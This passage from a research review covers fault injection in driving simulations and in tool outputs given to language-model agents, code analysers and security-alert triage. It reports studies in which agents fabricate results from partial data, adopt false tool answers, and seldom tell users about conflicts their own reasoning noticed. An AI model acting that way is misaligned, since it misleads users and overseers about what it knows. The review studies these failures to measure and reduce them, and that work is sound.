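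Better sampling can't correct a wrong error model, however. The figure of 5.0 × 10⁻¹⁵ is probably so small because the model draws each frame's miss independently, given the situation. Innes and Ramamoorthy give the example of a detector that is right 99% of the time at 20 frames a second. If its errors are independent, the probability of missing an obstacle for a full second is 0.01²⁰, or one in 10⁴⁰. If each miss had a 90% chance of being followed by another, and the overall miss rate were still 1%, the probability would be 0.01 × 0.9¹⁹, or about one in 740. A tester could find that failure with a few thousand ordinary runs.

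A hidden cause has a similar effect. Suppose the detector misses half of all frames in one in every hundred approaches, perhaps because of glare, and 0.5% of frames in the rest. The overall miss rate is again about 1%, but the probability of a one-second gap is roughly one in 100 million. Innes and Ramamoorthy acknowledge that they did not model the time of day, the weather or reflections from the road, all of which can last for a whole approach. A tester should therefore check in the recordings how often one miss follows another before spending effort on rare-event sampling.

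### Injected phantoms and the effect of duration

The error models of Piazzoni and colleagues and of Innes and Ramamoorthy produce no false alarms. Nascimento and colleagues injected phantoms and compared them with five other kinds of error at their junction without traffic lights. The controller predicts when the crossing vehicles will occupy the junction, picks the nearest gap it can reach, and adjusts the vehicle's speed to arrive in the middle of that gap.

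| Injected error | Odds of a collision, as a multiple of the baseline |
|---|---|
| Hidden vehicle | 5.20 |
| Blind region | 4.92 |
| Shift by an angle | 2.52 |
| Phantom vehicle | 2.23 |
| Delayed information | 1.81 |
| Proportional shift in position | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Hiding a vehicle is the most dangerous error, probably because it makes an occupied gap look free. Less obviously, a phantom vehicle can make the car unsafe as well as too cautious. If it makes a safe gap look occupied, the controller may abandon its plan and head for another gap at the wrong speed.

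This scenario probably understates the danger of phantoms, because all five other vehicles are on the crossing street and none is behind the car. On a busy road, braking hard for a phantom could cause a rear-end collision.

The experiment also varied how long errors lasted. Intermittent errors multiplied the odds of a collision by 2.34, and permanent ones by 3.86. For most kinds of error, the two settings can be compared fairly because they contain about the same total amount of error. At a probability of 10%, for example, the intermittent setting puts an error in 10% of the control cycles of every run, while the permanent setting puts an error in every cycle of 10% of the runs. Concentrating the same amount of error in fewer runs made collisions more frequent.

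Only about 18% of the runs in the permanent setting contained an error, so the effect on those runs must have been much larger than the overall ratio of 3.86. If the other runs crashed as often as the baseline, a run with a permanent error was roughly 17 times as likely to end in a collision as a baseline run. In the intermittent setting, the controller usually received correct information again within a few hundredths of a second and could recalculate before the car had moved far.

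The experiment covers only these two extremes, and recorded phantoms often last for durations in between. The comparison also pools all six kinds of error, so it doesn't isolate the effect of longer-lasting phantoms. A more useful test would keep the share of time with a phantom constant and vary each phantom's duration from a tenth of a second to ten seconds. The danger might fall again for very long phantoms, because the controller would have time to settle on another gap.

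None of these experiments varied the correlation between errors on different objects. EMPERROR can reproduce errors that several cars share, but Hanselmann and colleagues did not measure how much these shared errors affect the planner. A tester could do so by drawing several complete sets of errors for a scene and taking each car's errors from a different set. This would remove the correlation between cars while preserving each car's error rate. If the planner collided equally often with and without the correlation, the correlation would not matter for that planner.

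### False alarms that slow down the detector

A phantom object can also do harm without appearing in the car's path. *ADPerf* (Pham, Costa and colleagues, 2025) altered lidar data so that detectors reported additional objects, and measured how long the detectors took. It tested the lidar detectors of Apollo and of Autoware, another driving system, with fewer than 670 changes to the data points in each altered frame.

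The alterations increased the average processing time by up to 11.5 milliseconds. A system running at ten frames a second drops any frame that takes longer than 100 milliseconds, so even a small delay can cause dropped frames. The share of dropped frames rose by 9%, and the forecasts of other vehicles' movements changed significantly. Apollo is particularly vulnerable to delays in lidar processing because it waits for the lidar result before combining it with camera and radar data.

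False alarms can therefore cause misses. Adding phantom objects directly to the object list does not reproduce this effect, because the detector's workload stays the same. The tester can reproduce it by measuring how processing time grows with the number of detections and dropping or delaying frames accordingly.

Whether this leads to a crash probably depends on how many frames are lost in a row. In the junction experiment by Nascimento and colleagues, a delay of 20 control cycles (about 0.3 seconds) had no statistically significant effect on collisions, but a delay of 40 cycles (about 0.6 seconds) tripled the odds of one. At ten frames a second, a single dropped frame adds a delay of only a tenth of a second. Very crowded scenes are also rare in recordings. When Pham and colleagues replayed recorded drives through Apollo, it detected more than 50 obstacles in less than 0.3% of nearly 300,000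 frames. A test of this effect should focus on such scenes, because random sampling would rarely include them.

### From one simulated planner to real traffic

These experiments are strongest as evidence of cause and effect. A tester can repeat a scenario hundreds of times with the same software, change only the errors, and see whether the car crashes more often, which couldn't be done safely on a public road.

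The crash rate in traffic also depends on how often phantoms occur. Suppose a simulation shows that a phantom lasting one second causes a crash 2% of the time. If such phantoms occur once every 1,000 kilometres, they will cause a crash about once every 50,000 kilometres. If they occur once every 100,000 kilometres, they will cause a crash about once every 5 million kilometres. Only recordings from the road can show how often phantoms occur. The 2% depends on the mix of situations in the simulation, which should resemble the places where phantoms occur.

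Nascimento and colleagues used published incidents to gauge how often different failures occur. They conclude that missed detections are the most frequent failure among the major operators of self-driving cars, and that phantoms are a particular problem for Tesla's camera-based system. Published incidents are a weak basis for ranking failures by frequency, because public reports mostly cover errors that led to a collision or a recall.

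A result for one planner may also not hold for another. In tests by Wong and colleagues, GaussianNoise shifted the position planned for three seconds ahead by an average of 16 centimetres for PLT and 80 centimetres for the cruise control. Piazzoni and colleagues note that one planner may handle phantom objects well and wrong labels badly, while another does the opposite.

Even Hanselmann and colleagues' comparison of three detectors involves three planners, because they trained a separate version of the planner on each detector's output. Each version may have adapted to its detector's usual errors, so the similar collision rates don't show that the three detectors would be equally safe with the same planner.

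The effect of a perception error also depends on the road layout. In the junction experiment, shifting the perceived vehicles by 25° to the right multiplied the odds of a collision by 7.23, while the same shift to the left had no statistically significant effect. The traffic came from the left, so the result would presumably reverse if it came from the right.

If a software update changes only the planner, the tester can keep the detector's error model and repeat the runs, which takes little more than computing time. If the update changes the detector, the tester has to replay the recordings through the new detector and refit the error model, because the existing model describes the old detector.

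## Experiments that corrupt what tools return to language-model agents

A language-model agent gets most of its information from tools, such as a web search, a database or a program that runs code. Several research groups have corrupted the tools' answers to find out whether agents catch a wrong answer, use it, or give up.

### Intercepting a tool's answer

A language model uses a tool by writing a request that names the tool and gives the arguments. The surrounding program runs the tool and adds the result to the text the model reads next. To inject an error, a tester puts the tool inside a wrapper, which is code that receives the request and determines what to send back.

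*ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025) used a wrapper set to make 17.5% of tool calls go wrong, drawing a random number for each call. When a call goes wrong, the wrapper either sends an error message, such as a timeout, or alters the tool's real answer, for example by cutting off part of it.

A tester can also break whatever the tool works on. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave their agents a real file system and removed the access rights to a file before the run, so any attempt to open it produced an authentic error message from the operating system.

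Plausible false content takes more work to produce. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) sent real web search results to a second language model, which replaced the right answer with a chosen wrong one and rewrote the surrounding sentences to fit. If no result mentioned the right answer, the model added the wrong one to the most relevant result. The researchers discarded any result that still contained the right answer, so the agent found no counterevidence when it searched again.

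### Noise tuned to cause failures

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) chose which errors to inject in *AgentNoiseBench* by searching logs of conversations between users and agents for problems that were both common and damaging. Their tool noise consists of failed calls, incomplete answers, wrong facts, misleading content and useless extra text. Their user noise includes vague, contradictory and rambling instructions.

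The researchers took only the kinds of noise from the logs. A language model wrote the noise itself, following instructions that the researchers tuned by trial and error to reduce the success of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model, as much as possible while leaving every task solvable. They then used these instructions, without further changes, to test 24 models.

Noise reduced accuracy by an average of 20.8% relative to the score without noise. The table gives the mean success rate on each group of tasks, calculated from the published scores. The τ²-bench tasks are customer-service requests, the VitaBench tasks involve food delivery, shops and travel, and the search questions require facts from several documents.

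| Tasks | No noise | Tool noise | User noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| τ²-bench | 0.64 | 0.42 | 0.56 |
| VitaBench | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| Search questions | 0.36 | 0.29 | Not applicable |

Wang and colleagues conclude that agents are more sensitive to tool noise than to user noise. They suggest that a model can often work out what a confused user meant but not what a database contains. The difference in sensitivity is large on τ²-bench but tiny on VitaBench. It also depends on how severe the researchers made each type of noise, and no common scale exists for comparing a user's contradictory statements with a failed database call.

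Failed calls did more damage than other kinds of tool noise, such as incomplete answers and extra text. For most models, noise in the middle of a task was worse than noise at the start or end.

The researchers tuned the noise to cause failures, so the 20.8% is closer to the result of a worst-case search than to an estimate for ordinary use. The tuning doesn't seem to have exploited quirks of o3, though, because o3 had the smallest drop of any model on τ²-bench, where tool noise reduced its success rate from 0.70 to 0.57.

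### Plausible wrong answers from three tools

Yang and colleagues tested 14 models with three tools and measured the adoption rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent's final answer uses the injected error. They counted only runs in which the error had reached the agent. They chose this measure because a drop in the success rate doesn't show whether the agent believed the error or got stuck.

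The agents used web search to answer 418 factual questions. A plausible error was a real value that had once been right or was easy to confuse with the right one, such as a former German chancellor in place of the current one. The researchers also tried unrelated values, such as "11" for the chancellor's name, and invented ones, such as "Teslan Fengrave".

The second tool was a sub-agent, another language model to which the agent could delegate work. The agents had to summarise three documents and could ask the sub-agent for a five-sentence summary of each. In the plausible version, a false statement replaced a main claim. For example, the summary of the paper that introduced the Transformer stated that the network relies on convolution, when it relies on attention. A second version kept all the true claims and added a false one.

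The third tool ran code for 300 arithmetic problems. The wrapper multiplied every number in the program's output by a factor that made the result 1 to 100% too large, or too small by the same factor. In half the problems it also reversed the sign. A second version used errors of 101 to 10,000%. The factor stayed the same within each problem, so running the code again gave the same wrong result. An agent could have exposed the fault by printing a number it already knew.

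| Tool | Accuracy without the tool | Adoption of plausible errors | Adoption of other errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search | 54.7% | 68.0% | 12.6% (unrelated), 36.9% (invented) |
| Sub-agent | 28.8% | 40.1% | 27.3% (added claim) |
| Code execution | 85.3% | 35.5% | 24.5% (large error) |

Adoption rates varied widely between models. For plausible search errors, they ranged from 41.1% for Gemini 3.7 Flash to 83.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. For code execution, they ranged from 4.9% for Muse Glimmer to 60.4% for GPT-5.4-nano. Muse Glimmer adopted 67.7% of the plausible search errors, so a model that resists errors from one tool may not resist them from another.

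The 35.5% adoption rate for code execution also depends on the researchers' choice to reverse the sign of half the wrong results. Agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong results with the right sign but only 14.7% of those with the wrong sign. A real fault that never changed the sign would probably mislead agents more than 35.5% of the time.

### Errors that displace a right answer

An agent that knows nothing about a question has little choice but to trust its tool, so Yang and colleagues also calculated the override rate, which is the adoption rate on questions that the model answers correctly without the tool in at least two of three attempts. For plausible errors, the mean override rate was 56.4% for web search, 26.8% for the sub-agent and 33.5% for code execution.

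For example, all 14 models could correctly identify Laika as the first animal to orbit the Earth. After receiving corrupted search results, several named Albert II, a monkey that reached space earlier but never orbited.

A high override rate can reflect good judgment. The researchers also gave six of the models correct search results, and these models were right 94% of the time, compared with about 53% without a search. If real searches are usually right, it makes sense for a model to prefer them to its memory, especially because it can't reliably identify which of its memories are right. In the experiment that measured overrides, however, every search result was wrong. Adopting unrelated values is harder to excuse, because anyone who understood the question would reject "11" as the name of a chancellor.

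The researchers also ran the search test on four stronger models, using 90 of the questions and one attempt without the tool.

| Model | Adoption rate | Override rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 52.0% | 36.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 59.3% | 33.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 49.2% | 40.0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 48.9% | 34.9% |

These models did better than the average of the first 14, but they still adopted about half of the errors. With so few questions, the differences between the four could easily be due to chance. Claude Sonnet 5's override rate, for instance, has a 95% confidence interval of 14 to 55%.

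The problem persisted in 54 harder tasks, in which six models had to look up a fact and then use it in a calculation. Their accuracy was about 98% when both tools worked and 20 to 26% when both returned errors.

The highest rates, 94.7% for adoption and 91.9% for override, came from a test in which a sub-agent reported on a long document and the agent then answered a multiple-choice question. The override rate is probably inflated, because the agent could not read the document and each question had only four options. Random guessing gets at least two out of three attempts right about 16% of the time, so some of the "known" answers were probably lucky guesses.

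### Reasoning that contains the right answer

Some agents gave the wrong answer even though their reasoning contained the right one. Yang and colleagues examined the last part of the reasoning in runs where the agent adopted a plausible error. The table covers two Qwen models, whose full reasoning was available.

| Model and tool | Reasoning mentions a conflict | Reasoning mentions the right answer | Final answer warns the user |
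|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, search | 49.9% | 17.6% | 0.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, search | 59.3% | 28.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-30B, code | 87.9% | 73.0% | 0% |
| Qwen3-235B, code | 96.0% | 64.2% | 6.9% |

These percentages exclude the runs in which the agent noticed the error and rejected it. Across all 900 runs with a plausible code error, Qwen3-30B had the right number in its reasoning but submitted the wrong one in 29%, and Qwen3-235B did so in 12%. The conflict figures may be slightly too high, because the language model that labelled the reasoning found conflicts somewhat more often than human readers did.

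Warnings were rare for nearly all models. Across the search and code tests, models warned the user that the tool's output might be wrong in only 4.2% of the answers that contained an injected error. Excluding Muse Glimmer, which warned users in about half of such search runs, the figure was 1.5%. The low warning rate is more worrying than the override rate, because an agent that has good reason to trust its tool can still mention the conflict.

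The prompt may explain part of the result for code. It told the agents to use the tool to solve the problem, and a model might treat this as a request for the tool's number. Six models adopted the wrong number 40.2% of the time when it came from the tool, but 1.8% of the time when the user stated the same number in the question. The two set-ups also differed in other ways, including whether the agent had a tool. For search, the adoption rate was about the same whether the tool or the user supplied the passages.

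### Silent and visible faults

Kaynar and colleagues compared visible faults, which produce an error message, with silent faults, which return something that looks like a normal answer, in 30 tasks that involved files, databases and a local web server. Each task had a second route to the right answer in case the first failed. They tested four models (Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5) in 2,100 runs with faults.

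A judge model compared each final answer with the known correct answer. It counted an answer as fabricated if the agent stated a wrong or unsupported value as fact. It counted an answer as an honest failure if the agent reported that the data were unavailable or gave no result. Overall, 45.6% of the answers were correct, 17.3% were fabricated and 37.1% were honest failures.

| Fault | Error message | On retry | Correct | Fabricated | Honest failure |
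|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Partial answer | No | Same fault | 39.5% | 38.3% | 22.2% |
| Malformed answer | No | Same fault | 55.6% | 16.4% | 28.1% |
| Permission denied | Yes | Same fault | 6.6% | 15.3% | 78.1% |
| Login required | Yes | Same fault | 33.3% | 13.2% | 53.4% |
| Not found | Yes | Same fault | 58.6% | 11.1% | 30.3% |
| Program failed | Yes | Same fault | 55.6% | 11.1% | 33.3% |
| Timeout | Yes | Works half the time | 60.0% | 14.7% | 25.3% |
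| Network error | Yes | Works half the time | 58.3% | 13.9% | 27.8% |
| Database locked | Yes | Works half the time | 55.3% | 6.1% | 38.6% |

Partial answers led to by far the most fabrication. In one run, a tool returned only half the rows of a sales table, and the agent reported their sum, $32,000, as the total revenue, which was actually $48,750. The 38.3% probably understates the danger, because in 84 of the 307 runs with this fault, the tool's answer had nothing to cut or change, so the agent received correct data.

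Because these faults affected different tools and tasks, Kaynar and colleagues also ran a more controlled comparison, in which they kept the task and the point of failure the same and changed only what the tool returned. Agents fabricated an answer in 35.2% of runs when the tool returned partial data, 19.8% when it returned a valid but empty result, and 16.0% when it returned a message that the data were unavailable. This is good evidence that the content of a faulty answer affects how often agents fabricate.

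The gap varied between models. DeepSeek-V4 fabricated in 25% of runs with partial data and never after a clear refusal. For Llama-3.1-8B the two rates were 37% and 33%, so a clear error message does not reliably prevent fabrication.

### Brief and persistent faults

Retrying makes sense when a fault is brief, but when a fault persists, the agent has to find another source of information or admit that it failed. In the tests by Kaynar and colleagues, each retry after a timeout had a 50% chance of working, so an agent that retried up to three times would succeed 87.5% of the time.

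Agents gave a correct answer about as often after a missing file, which stayed missing, as after a timeout, so whether a fault persisted did not alone determine how well they recovered. The worst fault was a refused permission, but whether it was permanent depended on what the agent could do about it. When the researchers let agents change the access rights themselves, DeepSeek-V4's share of correct answers rose from 9.7% to 81.9%, while Llama-3.1-8B's rose only from 0% to 4.2%.

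Agents that retried a persistently failing call three or more times fabricated an answer in 7.0% of runs, compared with 20.7% for those that retried at most once. This doesn't show that retrying reduces fabrication, because the group that retried at most once includes nearly all the runs in which the tool returned partial or malformed output, with no error message for the agent to react to. When the tool refused permission or a login, the fabrication rate was between 11% and 15% however often the agent retried.

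Gupta tested brief faults in a more forgiving setting. Agents completed the task in 79 of 80 runs with timeouts, 78 of 80 with partial answers and 75 of 80 with rate limits, where the tool refuses a call because it has received too many requests. Gupta concludes that rate limits do the most harm, but a gap of four runs could easily be chance. The wrapper also drew each fault independently, so it would rarely reproduce a real outage, in which every call can fail for an hour.

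### Where the errors came from

None of these studies sampled its errors from a record of a real tool's mistakes.

| Study | Kinds of error | Content of the errors |
|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Common problems in interaction logs | A language model wrote it, with instructions tuned to hurt o3 |
| Yang and colleagues | The researchers' choice | Language models wrote the false text; a formula altered the numbers |
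| Kaynar and colleagues | Nine common failures | The operating system or local server produced three; the wrapper imitated the rest |
| Gupta | Common faults in online services | The wrapper sent error messages or altered real answers |

The error frequencies were artificial too. Gupta chose the share of each fault by hand, Kaynar and colleagues chose the 50% chance that a retry works, and Yang and colleagues made every tool answer wrong. So, as with the driving simulations, the results don't show how often an agent will be wrong in actual use. If a search tool gave a plausible wrong answer to 2% of questions and the agent adopted 68% of those answers, about 1.4% of the agent's answers would contain an error from the tool.

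Real errors might also be easier or harder to spot than the injected ones. A real search often returns one wrong page among several right ones, whereas Yang and colleagues removed every trace of the right answer. A company could get more realistic errors from its own logs, as in the earlier alert-monitor example.

### Prompts, labels and training as remedies

Yang and colleagues added one of three instructions to the prompt: to compare the tool's answer with what the agent already knew, to make one further check if the two conflicted, or to report any conflict to the user. The table shows the mean adoption rate for six models and, in brackets, their accuracy when the tool was right.

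| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code execution |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% (94.2%) | 39.0% (68.1%) | 40.2% (99.8%) |
| Compare | 67.6% (90.9%) | 29.3% (63.7%) | 31.2% (100%) |
| Verify | 70.0% (94.2%) | 35.2% (69.9%) | 30.4% (99.9%) |
| Report conflicts | 72.0% (93.3%) | 38.0% (66.4%) | 38.6% (99.9%) |

The instruction to compare reduced adoption the most for search and the sub-agent, but it also made agents reject some correct answers. Qwen3-30B's accuracy with correct search results fell from 90.7% to 71.5%. The researchers prefer the instruction to verify, which caused almost no such loss of accuracy. It might help more in practice, because in this experiment a second search could only return more corrupted results.

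Labels on the search results had a smaller effect. When each result had a "low" reliability label and the prompt told agents to consider it, mean adoption fell from 75.4% to 70.3%. With a "high" label, it was 74.9%. Without that instruction, the labels had no clear effect. Labels might help more if they marked some results as reliable and others as unreliable, since the agent could then choose a result marked reliable.

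Training on corrupted search results brought little improvement. The best method reduced Qwen3-30B's adoption rate by 4.7 percentage points but also reduced its accuracy with correct results by 1.7 points. The training sets were small, with 327 pairs of good and bad responses for that method, so this is weak evidence against training in general.

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) had more success with a larger programme. They trained two Qwen3 models by trial and error in simulated tasks, injected noise into up to half of the attempts, and made the noise harder as the models learned to cope with it. The table shows the mean success rate on the noisy tasks of AgentNoiseBench, averaged over six areas.

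| Model | Before training | After training without noise | After training with noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 14.9% | 22.1% | 25.9% |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.5% | 27.5% | 32.1% |

More than half of the improvement came from ordinary training. The training noise also came from the same categories as the test noise, so the extra gain might be smaller for other kinds of errors.

Researchers can also intervene inside the model. Yang and colleagues trained a simple classifier on three models' internal activity after the models had read a tool's output. The classifier distinguished correct from corrupted outputs almost perfectly, even though the agent had accepted both. Shifting Qwen3-30B's activity slightly towards the pattern for corrupted outputs reduced adoption from 58% to 45% and raised accuracy from 23% to 29%. The other two models became no more accurate overall. A stronger shift reduced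 Qwen3-30B's accuracy to 10% even when the tool was right.

Reasoning before acting seems to help, although the studies disagree. When Kaynar and colleagues made agents act without writing out their reasoning, fabrication rose from 17.3% to 25.6%. In tests by Yang and colleagues, both sizes of Qwen3 adopted fewer plausible errors from all three tools when they reasoned first. Wang and colleagues found no close link between reasoning and resistance to noise. But in their τ²-bench tests with tool noise, six of the eight models they tested in both modes kept a larger share of their score when reasoning, which suggests a modest benefit.

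Silent faults remained difficult under every remedy Kaynar and colleagues tried. An instruction never to invent data reduced fabrication from 17.3% to 13.7% overall but did not help with partial answers. They also added a supervisor that combined a stronger language model with code that checked whether the values in the answer appeared in the tools' output. It reduced fabrication to 10.8% overall, but only from 38.3% to 32.1% for partial answers. The supervisor started only after an error message, and it never intervened in 224 of the 324 runs with this fault. Even if it had, a sum of the rows the agent received would have passed, because the check used those same rows. A tool could make this fault visible by reporting how many rows it should have returned.

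## Experiments with false alarms and false assurances from a code analyser

A static analyser is a program that looks for flaws in source code without running it. Some developers pass its output to a language model, which then judges whether the code is vulnerable. The analyser can raise a false alarm by warning that a safety check is missing when it exists, or give a false assurance by reporting that a check exists when it is missing. Yang and colleagues found that agents often adopt plausible errors from tools. In *Trusting the Tool*, Liu and Gao (2026) tested whether the kind of error matters.

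### Paired functions and six sets of notes

The researchers used 916 pairs of C and C++ functions from PrimeVul, a public collection of real security flaws. Each pair contains a vulnerable function and the same function after developers patched it. A good auditor flags the first and clears the second, so a model that flags everything gets half the answers right. The researchers ran 16,572 audits across 11 model configurations from four vendors. The main results come from 187 of the pairs, and the researchers used the others mostly to test remedies.

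Liu and Gao wrote their own analyser. For each risky operation, such as an array access, its notes list the conditions that always hold when the program reaches that operation and the conditions that the function fails to guarantee. They then gave the models six versions of these notes.

| Notes | Functions |
|---|---|
| None | 374 |
| All true notes | 374 |
| True notes about operations that the patch affects | 189 |
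| True notes about other operations | 183 |
| False assurances that the missing check exists | 83 vulnerable |
| False alarms that the added check is missing | 97 patched |

In one pair, the function uses a number called pps_id to select an item from an array. The vulnerable version accepts negative numbers, which point outside the array. Its false assurance reads "pps_id >= 0 is checked before this access (line 12)", but line 12 only returns −1. The patched version rejects negative numbers on line 11. The researchers create a false alarm for such a function by replacing the true note about the new check with the old warning that pps_id may be negative. A model can refute either false note by reading the function.

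Even a false note about pps_id could help the model by directing it to that array access. Liu and Gao therefore compared each set of false notes with true notes about the same operations, so that only the truth of the notes differed.

The true notes on a vulnerable function contain a correct warning about the flaw, and in this comparison the false assurance replaces it. A drop in detection could therefore come from losing the warning as well as from the false claim.

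### The effect of true and false notes

Showing all the true notes raised accuracy by about 2 percentage points in the two configurations tested, a gain that was not statistically significant. The models could already read the code, so the notes probably gave them little new information.

The table gives the results for the first four configurations. The deepseek-v4-pro figures rest on fewer than 30 functions each.

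| Model | Vulnerable functions detected, true notes → false assurances | Patched functions cleared, true notes → false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| deepseek-chat | 75% → 64% | 67% → 79% |
| deepseek-flash, with reasoning | 87% → 90% | 37% → 55% |
| deepseek-v4-pro, with reasoning | 97% → 83% | 29% → 32% |
| qwen-plus | 88% → 87% | 31% → 39% |

Liu and Gao then tested seven more models. False assurances significantly reduced detection in four of them, by 19 points for glm-5.2 and kimi-k3, 14 for qwen3.7-flash and 13 for qwen3.7-max. False alarms did not significantly reduce accuracy in any of the 11 configurations.

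Part of the harm may come from losing a correct warning. For deepseek-chat, detection was about 6 points higher with true notes about the relevant operations than with no notes. That gain was not significant, but if it was real, losing it accounts for roughly half of the 11-point drop.

False alarms often helped because they made the model go to the line in question, where it found the check and cleared the function. After a false assurance, it more often repeated the claim as fact and moved on. Judging by the wording of its answers, deepseek-chat disputed a note in 80% of audits with false alarms and 28% of audits with false assurances. One exception was qwen-plus, which disputed false assurances slightly more often than false alarms and whose detection rate hardly changed.

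Another possible explanation is that false assurances are harder to refute, because confirming that a check is missing takes more reading than finding one that is there. To test this, the researchers asked deepseek-chat to verify each claim separately. It refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could usually spot both when asked. However, it refuted every false assurance in only 36 of 57 vulnerable functions, while it refuted every false alarm in 48 of the 57 patched versions. Difficulty therefore probably explains some of the gap.

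### Measuring which way the verdict moves

Accuracy can hide a model's trust in its tool. With true notes, qwen-plus already flagged 77% of functions as vulnerable, so a false alarm had few left to change. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

- Assurance shift = P(safe | false assurances) − P(safe | true notes), for vulnerable functions
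- Alarm shift = P(vulnerable | false alarms) − P(vulnerable | true notes), for patched functions
- Asymmetry = assurance shift − alarm shift

The asymmetry is zero if a model follows both kinds of false note equally. The researchers devised this measure after seeing results from the first four configurations, so they wrote down their hypothesis and analysis plan before running the seven new models. No outside party recorded the date of that plan.

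In the new models, the assurance shift averaged +0.11 and the alarm shift −0.06. The asymmetry averaged +0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.24) and was positive in six of the seven models.

A positive asymmetry can arise because false assurances mislead a model or because false alarms backfire. In the first four configurations, the asymmetry averaged +0.13, but the assurance shift was only +0.03. The replication is better evidence of harm because most of its asymmetry came from the assurances. However, the measure can't detect trust in a model that flags nearly everything, such as kimi-k2.6, whose verdicts didn't shift with either kind of false note.

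### Instructions and separate verification

Liu and Gao tried eight ways to make models check assurances. The table shows how the main ones changed detection of vulnerable functions when the notes gave false assurances.

| Remedy | Model and functions | Change in points | Significant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruct the model to quote the code before relying on a note | deepseek-chat, main set | +11 | No |
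| Present assurances as claims to verify | deepseek-chat, main set | +18 | Yes |
| The same | deepseek-chat, new functions | +8 | No |
| Verify claims in a separate call and show which ones failed | deepseek-chat, development set | +13 | Yes |
| The same | deepseek-chat, final test | +12 | Yes |
| The same | qwen-plus, final test | +6 | No |

Presenting assurances as claims to verify seemed to be an excellent remedy at first, but the researchers had picked it as the best of four using the same 83 functions on which they measured its effect. The best of several noisy results usually looks better than it is. When the result failed to replicate, the researchers developed further remedies on one set of functions and tested the best one once on a different set.

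The most effective method starts with a separate call in which the model checks the analyser's claims against the code. It marks each claim as confirmed, refuted or unclear and quotes the line of code that decides it. The audit then receives the analyser's notes along with a list of the claims that the code contradicts. Simply withholding the refuted claims helped less. Printing the source line next to each note also helped less, and it had no effect on detection even when the line plainly contradicted the note.

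When the notes were false, separate verification raised deepseek-chat's detection rate from 54% to 66%. That is higher than the roughly 60% it reached on the same functions with true notes and no verification. The likely reason is that refuting a false assurance points the model to the flaw, as when a list shows that the code does not check for negative numbers. An analyser that reported nothing about the flaw would give no such clue.

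The remedy may still work for qwen-plus. The 95% interval for its effect there runs from −1 to +13 points, while the interval for deepseek-chat runs from +5 to +19, so the true effects could be the same. But detection with true notes fell by 5 points for qwen-plus, which could be due to chance or to the remedy.

The verifier wrongly refutes too many true warnings for its verdicts to be final. When deepseek-chat checked true notes, it wrongly refuted 45% of the warnings, compared with 2% of the assurances. This did no measurable harm to deepseek-chat's audits in the final test, perhaps because the refuted warnings stayed visible. A pipeline that deleted them automatically could discard warnings about real flaws.

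The alert study by Tsegai and colleagues also supports using a separate check. Two of the agent designs in the study reviewed their own decisions within the same conversation. One corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and the other corrected 25 but changed 132. In the researchers' own design, one agent challenges a proposed decision without seeing the reasoning behind it, and a second agent makes the final decision. The second agent corrected 31 wrong proposals and reversed no correct ones. It could also request more evidence, so separation may not be the only reason for the improvement.

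### Fabricated notes and an analyser's real mistakes

Liu and Gao made up the false notes, rather than sampling their analyser's own mistakes, so that they would know which notes were true. As with the corrupted tool answers, the results therefore don't give an error rate for actual use. The functions in the main set had at most 150 lines, and everything needed to refute a note was in view. A real false assurance might be harder to catch, because in a large program the missing check might belong in another file.

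The prompt may also have encouraged trust by telling the models that the analysis "is exact for this function's code". That statement applied equally to alarms and assurances, so it doesn't easily explain the asymmetry, but describing the analyser as fallible might have reduced the harm.

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (Du, Feng and colleagues, 2026) uses real alarms from an analyser at the Chinese technology company Tencent. Developers and then professional reviewers had checked 433 alarms about three common types of bug, and 328 (76%) were false. The best method combined static analysis with a language model. It extracted the conditions that must all hold for the program to reach the suspected bug, and the model judged whether they could all hold at once. This removed 94 to 98% of the false alarms and kept most of the real ones, in a fraction of the 10 to 20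 minutes that a developer spends on each alarm.

This agrees with Liu and Gao's finding that models are good at checking alarms. But the Tencent data contain no false assurances, because reviewers only examined code that the analyser had flagged. A company could collect some by taking bugs it found by other means and looking up what the analyser had reported about the code containing them.

A model that removes false alarms can also remove real ones. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Program Analysis, Part III* (2026) describes a system that limits this risk by leaving the decision to a conventional analyser. The model prepares a small piece of the program, and the analyser determines whether the reported error is possible. On 200 warnings about Android drivers, the system removed 49 to 64% of the 160 false alarms, depending on the model, and kept all 40 confirmed bugs. With so few bugs in the test,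 the true loss rate could still be as high as 9%. When the researchers let the model make the final decision, it began to dismiss real bugs.

### Triage of security alerts

The same trade-off appears when language models sort security alerts. *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) simulated a large company's network, with logs from 35 sources and 26 types of attack. Software combined weak signals into alerts, and a language model then decided which alerts to close. In one run, the alerts covered 39 attacks. An attack counted as lost only if the model closed every alert about it.

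| Set-up | False alarms per day | Attacks lost |
|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite | 2.7 | 17 of 39 |
| Gemini 3.1 flash-lite, with a limit on closing | 7.3 | 11 of 39 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 of 39 |

Both models removed about 90% of the false alarms but missed 31 to 44% of the attacks. The limit allowed a model to close an alert only if its stated confidence was at least 90% and the alert's risk score was below 0.9.

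Canale then built a pipeline that sends alerts with a risk score of 0.9 or more, and certain rare and severe signals, straight to an analyst. Over three simulated periods, 102 of 127 detected attacks reached analysts regardless of the model's decision. Gemini 4 missed none of the other 25 and cut false alarms from 17.8 to 5.8 a day. In three further periods, it missed four attacks.

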